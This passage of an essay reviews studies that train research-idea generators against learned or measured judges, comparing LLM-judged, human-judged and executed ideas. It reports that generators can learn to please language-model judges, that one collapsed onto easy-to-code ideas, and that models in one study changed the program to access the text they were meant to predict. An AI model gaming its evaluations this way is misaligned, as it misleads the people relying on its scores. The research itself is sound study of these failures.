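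The judge in these tournaments was a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version, which had scored 77.3% on the first test set. A 30-billion-parameter generator trained against it beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the starting papers came from later months. For a 4-billion-parameter generator, the figures were 76.5% and 76.0%.

### Ideas that nobody has yet cited

GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro decided those comparisons by majority vote. Tong and colleagues define a generator's skill as the expected number of citations for its ideas, but an idea that exists only as an invented abstract has no citations. So they asked the three models which of two ideas had the higher citation count, using the same prompt used to train the judge.

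They defend this by reporting that the three-model vote was right on 84.4% of their citation pairs, but those pairs consisted of real papers. LitBench's judge was much less accurate on machine-written stories than on human ones. Research abstracts pose a further problem because a published abstract usually describes completed work, while a generated one can describe any method and claim any benefit. Training on finished work does little to teach a judge to discount such claims.

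Most of the larger generator's improvement needed no citation data. In a control experiment, Tong and colleagues trained it against the untrained version of the small judge, and it still beat its original version 73.0% of the time. That is 23 points above an even contest, and training the judge on hundreds of thousands of citation pairs added another 8.5. Perhaps the untrained judge could already predict fairly well what researchers cite. But the generator may also have learned to write abstracts that language models in general rate highly, which would raise its win rate with the three evaluators whether or not a scientist would prefer the abstracts.

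Other evidence makes this second explanation hard to dismiss. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which language models reviewing papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on language models and that nobody has tested the ideas in experiments. Their results support their title's claim about judging much more strongly than its claim about proposing.

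### One judge for each researcher

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, did ask people, though only two of them. They collected 400 requests that researchers had submitted to an ideas service and had five language models write 2,000 ideas in response. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2, and three language models scored the same ideas in more detail. Gu and colleagues then trained a separate judge on each rater's verdicts and tested all five judges on ideas for requests they had not seen. The table gives their pairwise accuracy in predicting the two people's preferences:

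| Judge trained on the verdicts of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Second researcher | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The two researchers' tastes were fairly similar, and a judge trained on either one's preferences predicted the other's far better than any judge trained on a language model's verdicts. The judge trained on Haiku's verdicts predicted the second researcher's preferences worse than chance. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the judges trained on models' verdicts also received a literature review, and two researchers are too few to represent a profession. But the result is a reason to be wary of using language models in place of scientists to evaluate ideas, as Tong and colleagues did.

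Gu and colleagues next trained a small generator against each judge. They expected the generator to raise its score with polished wording and claims about experiments nobody had run, so another model first rewrote each idea in neutral language, and the judge scored only the rewrite. A separate model deducted points for ideas that misrepresented or repeated earlier work, or that were impractical, insignificant or incoherent.

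Without knowing which model had written which idea, the first researcher preferred the resulting ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs, and the second did so in 17 of 30. If neither had any real preference, they would still favor the resulting ideas in at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by then. The result is encouraging, but establishing the advantage would take a few hundred more comparisons.

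The quality deductions may have mattered more than the learned taste. In tests with Terra as both the target and the evaluator, the full system beat a version without the deductions 69 to 7, and a version without the taste judge 51 to 25. Selecting among the untrained generator's drafts seems to have helped little. Terra picked the trained generator's idea over a single untrained draft in 60 of 76 pairs, and over the best of eight untrained drafts, as chosen by Terra's own judge, also in 60 of 76.

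All these comparisons show which proposal someone prefers to read. Gu and colleagues say that measuring the ideas' scientific impact would require carrying out the studies.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid people to do this. In the team's earlier experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, expert reviewers had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, without knowing the source of each. In the new study, 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and people had produced the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas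 had come from.

| Average score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas, as proposed | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposed | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead, but their lead was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The AI ideas therefore lost the advantage they had on paper, but it is unclear whether they were actually worse.

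Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements", but for many ideas the experiments did not show them. Reviewers who saw the experiments also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some AI proposals had gained credit for ambitious plans. In one, native speakers and cultural experts were to assess a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer marked the paper down for that. Leaving out the six AI ideas with changes of this kind did not alter the conclusions.

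A judge trained on the first reviewers' scores for the proposals, and able to reproduce them perfectly, would have preferred the AI's ideas as a group. A generator trained against that judge would have learned to write more proposals like them. Across individual ideas, the scores given before and after the work was done were only weakly correlated in most cases. The experts were well qualified, but the proposals did not contain the information they needed.

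The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the size of the gap may be very different for other fields or current models. The method is still useful and isn't prohibitively expensive. At the rates Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid, wages, bonuses and reviews come to about $2,900 an idea, before computing costs. Facebook, by comparison, recorded the results of hundreds of thousands of ad variations as part of its normal business.

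### Letting a machine run the experiments

For some questions in AI research, a computer can carry out an idea and measure the result, so no judge has to predict it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. One language model proposes changes to a training program, a model writes the code, and the system runs it. The first task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems as accurately as possible in a fixed time. The second was to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

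They first used the results to guide a search. In each of ten rounds, the proposing model saw earlier ideas and their scores, and either combined successful ones or tried something new. On mathematics, the best idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the speed task, the best idea cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though human experts had got it down to 2.1. Searching this way also beat generating the same number of ideas independently and keeping the best when the two were compared on the speed task, so the proposing model was evidently making good use of the earlier scores.

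Si, Yang and colleagues then used the same measured results as rewards to train an idea generator. Average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best idea in each batch showed no clear improvement. Ideas whose code failed scored zero, so the generator could raise its average by proposing ideas that were easy to program. On the speed task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

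No learned judge produced these scores, so a judge's errors can't explain the collapse. Like the story generator that Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's verdicts, this generator had learned to repeat what reliably scored well. A higher average is useful in advertising, but in research one excellent idea can be worth more than a hundred sound ones. Measuring the real outcome prevents a generator from scoring well with output that only looks promising, but a developer still has to decide whether to reward the typical result or the best one.

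Even measured outcomes need safeguards against false improvements. While developing the system, Si, Yang and colleagues repeatedly found that models had changed the program so that it had access to the text it was supposed to predict. They responded by keeping the evaluation settings fixed and checking predictions one token at a time. They also warn that an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

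### Clicks and citations as measures of quality

Jiang and colleagues accept that advertisers usually want purchases and that clicks are a substitute, but argue that purchases are too rare to provide a usable signal. If 3% of people click and one click in fifty leads to a sale, a text with 2,000 views produces about 60 clicks and one sale. Comparing two texts by one sale each would be nearly useless. They add that thousands of people in effect rate every text, whereas ordinary preference data may depend on a handful of paid annotators.

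That is a good reason to train on clicks, but it doesn't show that the extra clicks led to extra sales. An ad that makes a dull product sound mysterious may attract people who leave as soon as they see the product. Meta couldn't compare purchases between two texts, but with a large enough test it could compare them between the two groups of advertisers. People can also click within a second and soon regret it, so a click is far from a considered judgment of the writing. It comes closer to measuring quality in an ad than it would in a story, because the main purpose of these ads is to get people to respond.

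Citations are closer to an expert verdict. Tong and colleagues describe them as a community's judgment, formed as researchers reuse and extend one another's work, and appeal to Hume's idea of a standard set by qualified critics. People who cite a paper usually know the subject, but they also cite papers for supplying a convenient dataset or for making a mistake that needs correcting. An early lead in citations may also attract more of them, as an early lead in downloads did in the Music Lab experiment. Tong and colleagues concede that their controls can't remove every bias and that important papers may be ignored at first. They define impact over a paper's whole life, but their test on papers from 2025 used citation counts from July 2026, which cover at most 19 months.

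They could still test the generator on an outcome closer to the one they care about. Researchers could carry out ideas from the trained and untrained generators, assigned at random, and experts could review the finished papers within a few months. Citations could be counted later. Si, Hashimoto and Yang required participants who published their projects to disclose whether the idea came from a person or a machine. That disclosure might affect how often others cite a paper, but it would be the same for every paper in a comparison between two versions of one generator.
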